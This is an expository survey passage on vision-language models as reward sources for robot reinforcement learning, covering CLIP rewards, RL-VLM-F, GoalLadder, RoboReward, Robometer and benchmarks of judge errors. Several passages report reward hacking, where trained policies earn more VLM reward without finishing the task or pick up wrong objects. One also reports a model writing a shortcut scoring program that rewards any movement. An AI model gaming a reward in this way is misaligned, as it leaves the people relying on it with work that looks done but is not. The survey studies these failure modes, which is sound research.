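Reward code and written descriptions both need someone to measure the right variables, which can be hard outside a simulator. A vision-language model (VLM) can instead work from camera images, and most robots already have a camera. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues suggested using VLMs as a next step after their negotiation games. A model such as Flamingo, an early VLM from DeepMind, could receive more complex states as images, while the user would still state the goal in plain words.

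### The case for leaving out the description

Wang and colleagues developed this idea in RL-VLM-F. Their case for it comes down to four premises:

1. Images are available without access to the simulator's internal variables.
2. A VLM has learned from a huge number of images and texts how pictures relate to words, so nobody has to explain which pixels are the drawer.
3. One image, or a short sequence of images, shows how good a state is.
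4. The goal is easy to state in a sentence.

If all four are true, the goal is the only text a person has to write for a new task, and the system no longer needs a state-to-text function d.

Camera images are easier to get than exact object positions. Wang and colleagues used images only for the reward, but policies can use them too. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to pick up a banana and open a drawer, giving the policy only a camera image and the arm's own readings.

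A VLM may misinterpret the images. VLMs learn largely from photographs, and a simulator's graphics can look very different. Rocamonde and colleagues, for example, could train an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill only after they gave the scene realistic textures. A still image also leaves out information such as speed, and Wang and colleagues limit their method to tasks where success is visible.

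### Scoring an image against a sentence

The simplest image rewards use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP uses one neural network to turn images into vectors and another to turn sentences into vectors. Training on captioned images moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the two vectors as the reward:

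$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

Here l is the goal, ψ(s) is the image of the state, and the subscripts L and I mark the language and image networks. ELLM uses the same measure to compare two phrases, but this system compares a phrase with an image and never describes the state in words. CLIP computes the goal's vector only once because it stays the same throughout training, but CLIP has to process an image for every state that receives a reward.

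An image's vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the background. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues propose goal-baseline regularization. The designer writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is just "a humanoid robot". The reward becomes

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2,$$

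where **g**, **b** and **s** are the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1. L is the line through **b** and **g**, and proj_L **s** is the point on that line closest to **s**. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move the image's vector towards the line. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, because ‖**s** − **g**‖² equals 2 − 2 **s**·**g** for vectors of length 1. When α is 1, only the image's position along the line counts.

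In an invented three-dimensional example, **b** = (1, 0, 0), **g** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third number stands for unusual lighting.

| Image | Vector | Reward if α = 0 | Reward if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling, unusual lighting | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.800 | 0.996 |
| Robot halfway to kneeling, normal lighting | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.960 | 0.964 |

Plain similarity gives more reward to the robot that is only halfway down, because the lighting lowers the kneeling robot's score. Full projection removes the effect of the lighting, so the kneeling robot earns more. But it can also discard something important, since two short sentences may not capture everything that separates success from failure. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

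### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

Their main experiment trained a simulated humanoid robot to take up eight poses. The simulator has a reward for standing up, but none for poses such as the splits, which would be awkward to define by joint angles. The researchers wrote one sentence per pose and kept the first wording they tried.

Five poses had a success rate of 100%: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Putting hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms had 0%. The robot has round feet, so standing on one leg may be impossible. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not detect such small differences.

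These figures show the method at its best. For each pose, the researchers took the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one researcher watched 100 of its episodes. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The 100% scores are impressive for a reward that took one sentence to write, but they don't measure how often a single training run would succeed.

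The five successes all used plain similarity, without goal-baseline regularization. On the three poses that failed, a small amount of regularization made little difference and larger amounts made the results worse. For kneeling, it brought the reward closer to human labels, and it helped small CLIP models more than large ones. It therefore seems most useful for correcting a weak model.

The size of the model mattered much more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the kneeling robot with four CLIP models. The largest led to 100% success in two runs, and the three smaller ones led to 0%. The researchers also measured each reward function directly, using a distance called EPIC. For a goal that the agent either has or has not reached, this distance is

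$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a person's labels of which images show the goal. D is 0 if they agree perfectly and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. It improved smoothly as the models grew, although the agent's success jumped from nothing to 100% between the two largest. A reward function can therefore be getting better for some time before any agent succeeds with it.

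### Turning similarity into a yes or no

A cosine similarity has no natural cut-off for success. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, get around this by comparing the goal with a list of other goals. They turn the similarities into a probability for the intended goal l:

$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'} \exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}$$

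Here f and g are CLIP's image and text networks, o is the image, and the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The number τ controls how strongly small differences affect p. The reward is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the goal is to open Chrome on a phone, and the list contains nine other apps. The screen has a similarity of 0.30 to the sentence about Chrome and 0.25 to each of the others. With τ = 0.01, p is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, so the agent would earn the reward at a threshold of 90%. Because this calculation compares the goal only with the listed alternatives, a screen that shows none of the ten apps could also pass if it resembled the sentence about Chrome slightly more than the others.

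Baumli and colleagues used this reward to train agents on an emulated Android phone and in a simulated house, where the agents had to find, lift and move objects. As the agents earned more CLIP reward, they also achieved more of the real goals. Across CLIP models ranging from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents. The researchers saw no sign that agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward. The setup made such errors harder to exploit because each episode ended at the first reward, so an agent could not keep collecting a false one.

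The goal may be the only thing a designer has to put into words, and its wording made a big difference. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe pictures and seldom give commands. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) automates the search for good wording. It uses three to ten demonstrations to adjust the instruction given to a VLM, aiming to remove false positives while keeping true positives. The VLM needs no further training.

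### Comparing two images

Wang and colleagues argue that raw scores from CLIP and similar models are too noisy to train on. RL-VLM-F instead asks a larger VLM which of two images is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. It begins with a random policy and a random reward model, then repeats this cycle:

1. The agent acts in the environment. The system stores every transition, along with an image of each state.
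2. The policy trains on the stored transitions, with rewards from the current reward model.
3. At regular intervals, the system draws random pairs of stored images. For the robot-arm tasks, it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 steps.
4. The VLM compares each pair. If it finds no difference, the system discards the pair.
5. The reward model, a neural network that takes an image as input, trains on the labels collected so far.
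6. The system recalculates the reward of every stored transition with the updated reward model.

The last step is necessary because the policy learns from old transitions as well as new ones. Without it, the policy would train on rewards from several versions of the reward model at once.

The reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, where each segment is a single image. The VLM processes only a small sample of the images, and the reward model, which takes much less compute to run, estimates rewards for the rest.

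Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks. One was CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. In three others, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a football into a goal or sweep a cube into a hole. The last three were the cloth, rope and water tasks. Only the goal in the prompt changed from task to task.

They compared the results with those of several other reward methods:

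- Two methods scored each image by its similarity to the goal, one with CLIP and the other with BLIP-2, a later model.
- A third asked the same VLM to score single images from 0 to 1, and trained a reward model on the scores.
- On the robot-arm tasks, a text-only version of RoboCLIP measured the similarity between the goal and a video of the whole episode.
- As an expected upper limit, they trained agents on preference labels computed from each benchmark's own reward function.

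RL-VLM-F did better than all the other VLM methods on every task. CLIP and BLIP-2 could solve only CartPole. CLIP's poor result may depend on model size, which determined whether Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel. Comparing RL-VLM-F with direct scoring is more informative, because both methods used the same VLM and number of queries. In the drawer task, most of the direct scores were 0, so the reward model apparently learned to predict 0 everywhere. A comparison between two images can still favour one when both show failures, which gives the agent something to learn from early on.

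RL-VLM-F also matched or beat the benchmark's own preference labels on six of the seven tasks. It beat them on sweeping the cube into the hole. Wang and colleagues think this is because the hand-written reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, even though the task does not require grasping. The prompt mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole.

The cloth task, one of the main examples in their case for using images, was the exception. Gemini-Pro, the VLM they used for the other six tasks, judged the folds badly, so they switched to GPT-4V. A usage quota limited them to 500 comparisons, while the robot-arm tasks were allowed up to 20,000. The agent still came closer to a diagonal fold than those trained with the other VLM methods.

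The rope result supports their argument better, because the agent straightened the rope completely. Current VLMs are much stronger than the two in this experiment, so the trouble with cloth is weak evidence of how well a model from 2026 would judge a fold.

### The description that the model writes

RL-VLM-F still uses text descriptions of the images. Each comparison takes two prompts. The first contains both images and asks what each one shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second contains these questions and the VLM's answers, but not the images. It asks for a 0 if the first image is better, a 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the answers are inconclusive or there is no difference. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that a text-only model could handle this second step.

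The label therefore comes from text:

$$y = g\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(l,\; d_{\mathrm{VLM}}(\psi(s_1), \psi(s_2), l)\big)\Big)$$

This is close to the formula for a language model that reads a description, with the VLM as the state-to-text function. The same kind of omission can occur. If the VLM describes both a hovering cup and a cup at rest as "on the shelf", the second prompt has no information to distinguish them, even if the images are clear.

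A description from a VLM still has advantages over a template. A programmer has to decide before training which facts a template will print, whereas the VLM writes a new description for each pair, with the goal in its prompt. It can mention a wrinkle that nobody anticipated or measured. But its choice of facts can change from one pair to the next, so a designer can't find every omission by reading the code, as they could with a template. Comparing a sample of the descriptions with the images would catch some omissions.

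Having the model write an analysis first also seems to improve the labels. When Wang and colleagues instead used a single prompt that contained the images and the same questions but asked for the label directly, agents did worse on three of the four tasks. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the written analysis from that of the separate second step, and the result may not hold for newer models, which often already reason at length before answering.

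RL-VLM-F removes the need to write d by hand and fill it in with simulator variables. This helps considerably, particularly with a real robot, but it does not mean that the reward no longer depends on a description.

### Making comparisons go further

Luu and colleagues keep the two prompts but show the VLM three frames from each segment of behaviour: the first, the middle and the last. Three frames can also reveal movement. Their method, PLARE, then does without a reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it replaces the sum of predicted rewards with

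$$\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where α is a scaling constant, unrelated to the α in goal-baseline regularization. This sum is larger when the policy π is more likely to choose the actions in the segment. Training on the labels therefore makes the actions in preferred segments more likely, without a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

PLARE learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes, about half of them successful. Its success rate averaged 70.0% on four robot-arm tasks, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F. Imitating the recordings gave 51.9%, and the same training method with correct labels gave 78.3%. Most of the gap between PLARE and training with correct labels came from two tasks, sweeping a puck into a hole and opening a door. Because the agent never tried new behaviour during training, the experiment could not show whether it would have learned to exploit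 the VLM's mistakes.

*GoalLadder* uses comparisons to find a single image that best represents the goal. It works in three stages:

1. A VLM compares images from the agent's latest episode with the best image so far. Any that look better join a small set of candidates.
2. The VLM compares pairs of candidates, and each candidate has a rating that rises or falls with the results, as in the Elo system for chess.
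3. The agent earns more reward the closer its current image is to the top-rated candidate.

The ratings reduce the effect of mistakes. The expected result for candidate i against candidate j is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_j - e_i)/400}},$$

where e_i and e_j are their ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of 0.64. If a win counts as 1, as in chess, an upset by the weaker candidate raises its rating by 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points. One wrong answer can therefore change the order for a while, but later comparisons usually correct it. In RL-VLM-F, by contrast, a wrong label stays in the training data.

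To measure closeness, a separate network learns to compress each image into 16 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. It needs no labels, so it can learn from everything the agent sees. GoalLadder converts the distance between two images' numbers into a closeness score between 0 and 1, then raises that score to the 20th power to get the reward. A score of 0.99 gives a reward of about 0.82, while 0.9 gives only 0.12, which strongly encourages the agent to finish the task.

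Across two simple control tasks and five robot-arm tasks, agents trained with GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for RL-VLM-F. Both methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash and queried it at the same rate, and each result is an average of three training runs. Part of the gap may be due to a harder test, because these experiments left the robot visible, whereas Wang and colleagues had removed it from their robot-arm images. GoalLadder needed about 4,500 VLM queries per robot-arm task, few enough that a more expensive VLM would be affordable.

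The method works only if one picture can represent success, and it assumes that similar pictures mean similar progress. An image of a cup held just above a shelf may differ by only a few pixels from one of the cup resting on it, so the held cup could earn nearly the full reward even if the VLM had chosen the right goal image. The VLM is still asked what each image shows, but in the same prompt as the final question, so the images remain available when it answers.

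Several papers from 2026 extend RL-VLM-F in other ways. Katkuri and Kawada (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, have the VLM rank a list of images. They train the reward model with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three images, the expected order has a probability of

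$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49.$$

With two images, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of five images orders ten pairs in one query, but one misreading can put several of them in the wrong order. Katkuri and Kawada describe their results as competitive with pairwise labels. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines comparisons with absolute rewards for single states.

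*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of labels to supplement an existing task reward. In potential-based shaping, each state has a potential, Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from s to s′. An agent that returns to where it started gains nothing overall from these extras. In the standard theory, they do not change which policy is best, so bad labels can slow learning but should not make a wrong policy optimal. This safeguard requires a task reward that is already correct, such as a reliable signal of success.

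### Models trained to judge robots

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods. The early ones, such as CLIP rewards and RL-VLM-F, use general-purpose models as they are. More recent ones train a VLM on videos of many robots and tasks, so that one model can judge a new task without first learning a new reward function.

Such training needs examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot has succeeded if that was the instruction, but has made only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. They then trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score each video from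 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Without the created failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

Text descriptions also help create the new instructions. One VLM describes the video in detail, and a language model uses the description to propose tasks that the robot did not complete. If the description misses something, the proposed instruction may come with the wrong score. Another VLM check then removes examples whose score does not fit the video. These steps happen only while preparing the data, when there is time for checks that would be too slow during reinforcement learning. The finished model scores the video against the instruction directly, without a text description.

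Lee and colleagues used the larger model to improve a real robot arm's policy on two tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

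With 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two trials, so RoboReward may have been about as good as a person on the drawer task. Its advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a much more general model from Google, is harder to attribute to chance. These results are strong evidence that a VLM can provide useful rewards on real hardware without object positions or a hand-written description.

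Other systems keep a written description in the final step. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), one model compares two moments from an episode and writes a short account of the physical difference before it gives a reward of +1, −1 or 0. The aim is to base the reward on how objects interact rather than on superficial changes in the image. A simple program then extracts the number from the text, as Kwon and colleagues' function g did with "Yes" and "No". ProcVLM lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress from the list. Liang, Lin and colleagues, who review the method, warn that if the list is wrong, the model can produce a smooth progress score for the wrong procedure.

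*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of a reward without a state-to-text step, since the only words involved are those of the instruction. It inserts a special marker after each video frame in the input to a 4-billion-parameter VLM. Small added networks convert the model's internal vector at each marker into two numbers, one for progress and one for whether the robot has finished. The drawback is that nobody can read why the model gave a particular score.

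Robometer learned from more than a million recordings, including many failures. For a successful demonstration, the target for progress rises with time, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5. Failed attempts have no such scale, so the model learns only which of two videos is better, as in RL-VLM-F. Some training videos also run backwards part of the way, which teaches the model to lower its score when a robot undoes its work.

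Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked attempts that failed, partly succeeded or succeeded, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Comparisons are therefore useful even when the model's main output is an absolute score.

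In a test on a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Training with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70%, while RoboReward did not improve on the original 20%.

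Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 such judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were accurate enough to choose between whole attempts or filter out bad ones. Scores given during an attempt were less reliable because they tracked elapsed video time more closely than the robot's progress.

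## Where rewards from images still go wrong

Someone has to choose where to place the camera, what to point it at and which moments to record. In a simulator, someone also chooses what every surface looks like. These choices make up the rendering function ψ, and a poor choice can spoil the reward just as a poor description can, even though an image can seem more neutral than a sentence. A VLM can also misread an image that contains all the necessary evidence.

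### Images prepared for the model

In MountainCar, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a car starts in a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag on the hill, so the agent has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train an agent on rewards from CLIP with the default graphics, which are very plain. After they gave the scene realistic textures, the agent succeeded 100% of the time.

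The task was the same in both versions, so the difference came from ψ. The plain drawing of a hill probably resembled too few of CLIP's training images. Newer VLMs may handle simple graphics better. But a designer who saw only the failed training run could easily have blamed the goal sentence or the learning algorithm instead of the images.

Wang and colleagues edited their images in another way. For the robot-arm tasks, they made the robot transparent so that it never hid the drawer, football or cube. With a real arm, this would take extra software to remove the robot from the images. Making the robot transparent also removes information. If the goal is to put a cup on a shelf and let go, an image without the gripper can't show whether the robot has let go. None of the three robot-arm goals depended on the gripper in this way, but someone had to know that before hiding it.

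*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws each attempt's trajectory onto its final frame before a VLM compares two attempts, because the frame alone doesn't show how the robot got there. Somebody has to choose which point to trace, and the program that draws the path needs that point's position at every step. A real robot can usually work out its gripper's path from its joint positions, but tracing an object it pushed would require a tracker.

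Video also shows motion if the model receives enough frames. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces each attempt to 16 frames, and *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses as few as eight. In a 20-second recording, eight evenly spaced frames are almost three seconds apart, so a robot could drop a cup and pick it up again between two of them.

### What the camera cannot show

The cup example shows how aliasing works with images. Suppose that the only camera hangs directly above the gripper, whose housing is wide enough to cover both the fingers and the cup. Compare these two states:

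s₁ = (0.62, 0.10, 0.99, 0.62, 0.10, 0.99, 0.07)

s₂ = (0.62, 0.10, 0.95, 0.62, 0.10, 0.99, 0.09)

In s₁, the fingers hold the cup 4 centimetres above the shelf. In s₂, the robot has put the cup on the shelf, opened its fingers to 9 centimetres and raised the gripper by 4 centimetres, leaving the cup between the open fingers. The housing is in the same place in both states and hides everything that differs, so the images are identical, ψ(s₁) = ψ(s₂). But the correct reward is 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂. By the Δ/2 bound, any judge that works from this image is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them.

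A second camera, level with the shelf and 1.5 metres from the cup, would reveal the difference. If its focal length is 600 pixels, the 4-centimetre gap under the hovering cup takes up 600 × 0.04 / 1.5 = 16 pixels. But this camera shows depth poorly. If the robot held the cup at shelf height but 10 centimetres too close to the camera, in front of the shelf, the cup would appear 30 pixels wide instead of 28, which a VLM could easily miss.

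Some facts cannot be seen in an image, wherever the cameras are. A plain round lid looks much the same whether resting loosely on a jar or screwed on tight, because the difference is mostly force. A still image of a cup near the edge of a shelf does not show whether it is sliding. Images also leave out anything inside a closed drawer or outside the frame, so a robot that knocked a plate off the table could earn the same reward as one that did not. A written description can include such facts if a sensor measures them. For example, robot arms normally measure the speed of their own joints, and some also measure force.

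Liang, Lin and colleagues measured how often real cameras miss the evidence needed to judge a task. In their benchmark of 1,117 videos, up to three cameras recorded each attempt, and annotators rated each view. About a third of the views gave only partial evidence, and a few gave none.

The researchers then showed models the same moments from a good view and a poor one, and had them judge whether the robot had just moved closer to the goal or further from it. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and gave both directions equal weight. Nearly every model did worse with the poor view. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best, fell from 0.62 to 0.56.

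Extra cameras can make up for a poor main view. Five of the judges accept several camera views as separate inputs, and all five did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. However, changing which camera served as the main one changed their answers more often than rerunning the same input did. Someone still has to place the cameras so that together they show whatever determines success. For the cup, that person has to consider the gap under its base before training starts, much as a programmer would when writing a description.

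None of the 27 judges had a way to report that evidence was missing. When a view showed nothing of the task, most of the models that compare two frames still reported progress. RL-VLM-F lets its VLM decline to choose between two images. A similar option would be easy to add to a prompt for single scores, but it would help only if the model used it when evidence was missing.

### Clear images that the model misreads

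Lee and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether VLMs score robot videos correctly. It has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every label. The models score each attempt from 1 to 5. Most of the examples come from demonstrations in many laboratories, with failures created in the same way as for RoboReward's training data. Another 1,000 come from RoboArena, a project in which people scored real attempts, including natural failures.

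The table gives the average error, in points, for some of the 22 models. The overall figure averages across data sources, so RoboArena counts as only one of them.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
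| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.04 |

No model did well on every source. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one source and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best overall, had an error of 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. A model with a good average score may therefore still do poorly with a particular robot and camera.

The two RoboReward models are versions of Qwen3-VL that Lee and colleagues trained on 45,072 further examples. The extra training reduced the overall error by 0.23 points for the larger model and 0.19 for the smaller one. On RoboArena, it fell by only 0.08 and 0.12. Most of the improvement was therefore on videos whose failures came from the same procedure as the training data.

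GPT-5 mini's second place may also be inflated, because Lee and colleagues used that model to help create and filter the failures. The human check should have removed wrong labels, but the remaining examples may still be easy for GPT-5 mini. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

The benchmark ranked RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in the same order as the two real-robot tasks did. Two tasks are not many, but Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the trained agent's performance in simulated experiments, across three tasks and several versions of the model.

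In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models a simpler question, whether the robot had succeeded. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or about one wrong answer in four. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, below the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking at 0.69. The yes-or-no format may have disadvantaged RoboReward, since Lee and colleagues trained it to give scores from 1 to 5. But all five models in the test that were built to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they started from. Training on one collection of failures seems to carry over poorly to others.

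Accuracy depended heavily on what the models had to see in the video. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on a set of mistakes people made on purpose, but only 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole. No other model scored higher on assembly. In a wide shot of the workspace, the difference between a seated peg and an unseated one may cover only a few dozen pixels, and some of it may not be visible at all. Four of the 14 sources include recordings of force or sound, which the models did not receive.

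When the evidence was unclear, Gemma 4 31B, a strong model, tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues found this by reading the model's written reasoning, and they did not establish it for the other models. Longer reasoning did not help, and it tended to accompany wrong answers.

Memmel and colleagues describe a case of the same bias. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to give a reward at each moment for the task "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames. That program would reward almost any movement, including folding the shirt.

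A VLM can also make the same mistake as the rule that printed "The cup is on the shelf" too early. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports that VLMs often detect success while the robot is still picking up the object. The researchers trained agents on such rewards to fit a nut onto a peg with a robot arm. Over five training runs, the agents earned more and more reward from the VLM without ever completing the task.

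The wording of the goal is another source of error. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether a judge's reward stays the same when only the phrasing of the instruction changes. Its title suggests that the reward often changes.

### Accuracy in late 2026

Neither of these large tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The November benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues includes several recent models. It also tests whether a judge lowers its score when the robot undoes its own work, which a yes-or-no question cannot test.

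The table shows how well three general-purpose models detected such setbacks when given either two frames at a time or the whole video.

| Model | Input | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two frames | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Whole video | 24% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Two frames | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Whole video | 20% | 69% |
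| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two frames | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Whole video | 24% | 70% |

All three models missed most setbacks, even with two frames. They detected more setbacks that way, but most of their detections were false. An agent trained on these scores at every step would often keep its reward after undoing its progress.

General-purpose models were fairly good at noticing when the robot had dropped something, but much worse at noticing when it had put an object down neatly in the wrong place, because this looks like progress unless the model checks the location against the instruction. Some of the models trained on robot data noticed wrong placements more often, but none of them caught more than half.

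Such mistakes can become more common during training. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite *CriticHack*, an October 2026 benchmark, which found that training a policy against a fixed visual reward can increase its success rate and its number of wrong-object failures at the same time.

Judging finished attempts is much easier. When several attempts at a task were completed to different degrees, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, whereas a random choice would be right less than half the time. Memmel and colleagues tested how well newer models ranked a set of videos assembled by Robometer's developers, and obtained scores with their own method of 0.71 using GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 using Gemini 4 Argon, out of a possible 1.

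Current VLMs are often good enough to reward an episode at its end, but using them to reward every step is much riskier. Tests that only check whether scores rise during successful videos can also be misleading. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that a clock that ignores the video gets a perfect result on such tests.

### Remedies and the work they leave

Guo and colleagues made the VLM that judges success in their system stricter. The system trains a robot policy partly on imagined videos from a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The judge, a small VLM called Qwen3-VL 4B, picks out the successful videos, and the policy learns to imitate them.

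The researchers checked the VLM on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. When it had to answer yes or no, it approved 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes, so about a third of the attempts it approved were failures. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this greatly reduced false positives.

A strict threshold suits this system. It probably rejects more successful attempts, but the world model can always generate more videos. The policy also imitates the approved attempts without searching for new ways to earn approval, which limits the damage from any remaining false positives. After two rounds, the average success rate on five groups of tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that learned only from its real successes.

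The method still required a lot of work for each group of tasks. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on success labels for real attempts, collecting 50 attempts per group in each round. Choosing the threshold takes more labels, and 18 failures are too few to set it precisely. The approach also needs access to the model's word probabilities, which some commercial VLMs do not provide.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* changes the instruction instead. Its method, Demo2Reward, starts with three to ten demonstrations, in which a person has labelled when the task is complete. It then works as follows:

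1. The system cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments. A demonstration with 100 steps gives 100 clips.
2. The VLM judges the clips, using the current instruction.
3. A second VLM looks at some of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
4. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, and repeats the process 100 times.

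The score is

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The small weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives the main priority, but it has an odd consequence. An instruction that makes the VLM reject everything scores 1 + 0 = 1.00. One that accepts every success and only 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, although it would be far more useful for training. The researchers know that the search can get stuck on rejecting everything, so they run it several times with different starting points and different VLMs, and keep the best result.

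According to *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, agents trained with the tuned instructions did better on simulated tasks than agents trained with other VLM rewards that need few or no examples. The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot. It should be especially good at correcting rewards that come too early, because every demonstration of putting a cup on a shelf includes a moment when the cup is just above the shelf. But all the unfinished clips come from attempts that went on to succeed. A policy in training will fail in ways that no expert demonstrates, such as putting down the wrong object, and the tuned instruction has never been tested on those failures.

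Cropping the video needs less preparation and requires no labels or demonstrations. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash look at four frames and the instruction, draw a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt had worked, and then judge the cropped video. Cropping corrected 223 answers and made 160 correct ones wrong, raising balanced accuracy by 2.3 points on average. Accuracy on assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. The researchers applied cropping only to video from fixed cameras, and it cannot restore details that the original video never captured.

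Memmel and colleagues try to counter the bias towards success by hiding the goal from the model that describes the video. The first call to a VLM lists the objects in the scene. The second receives the list and the video, but not the instruction, and describes what the robot does. The third receives the description and the instruction, describes what success would look like, and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

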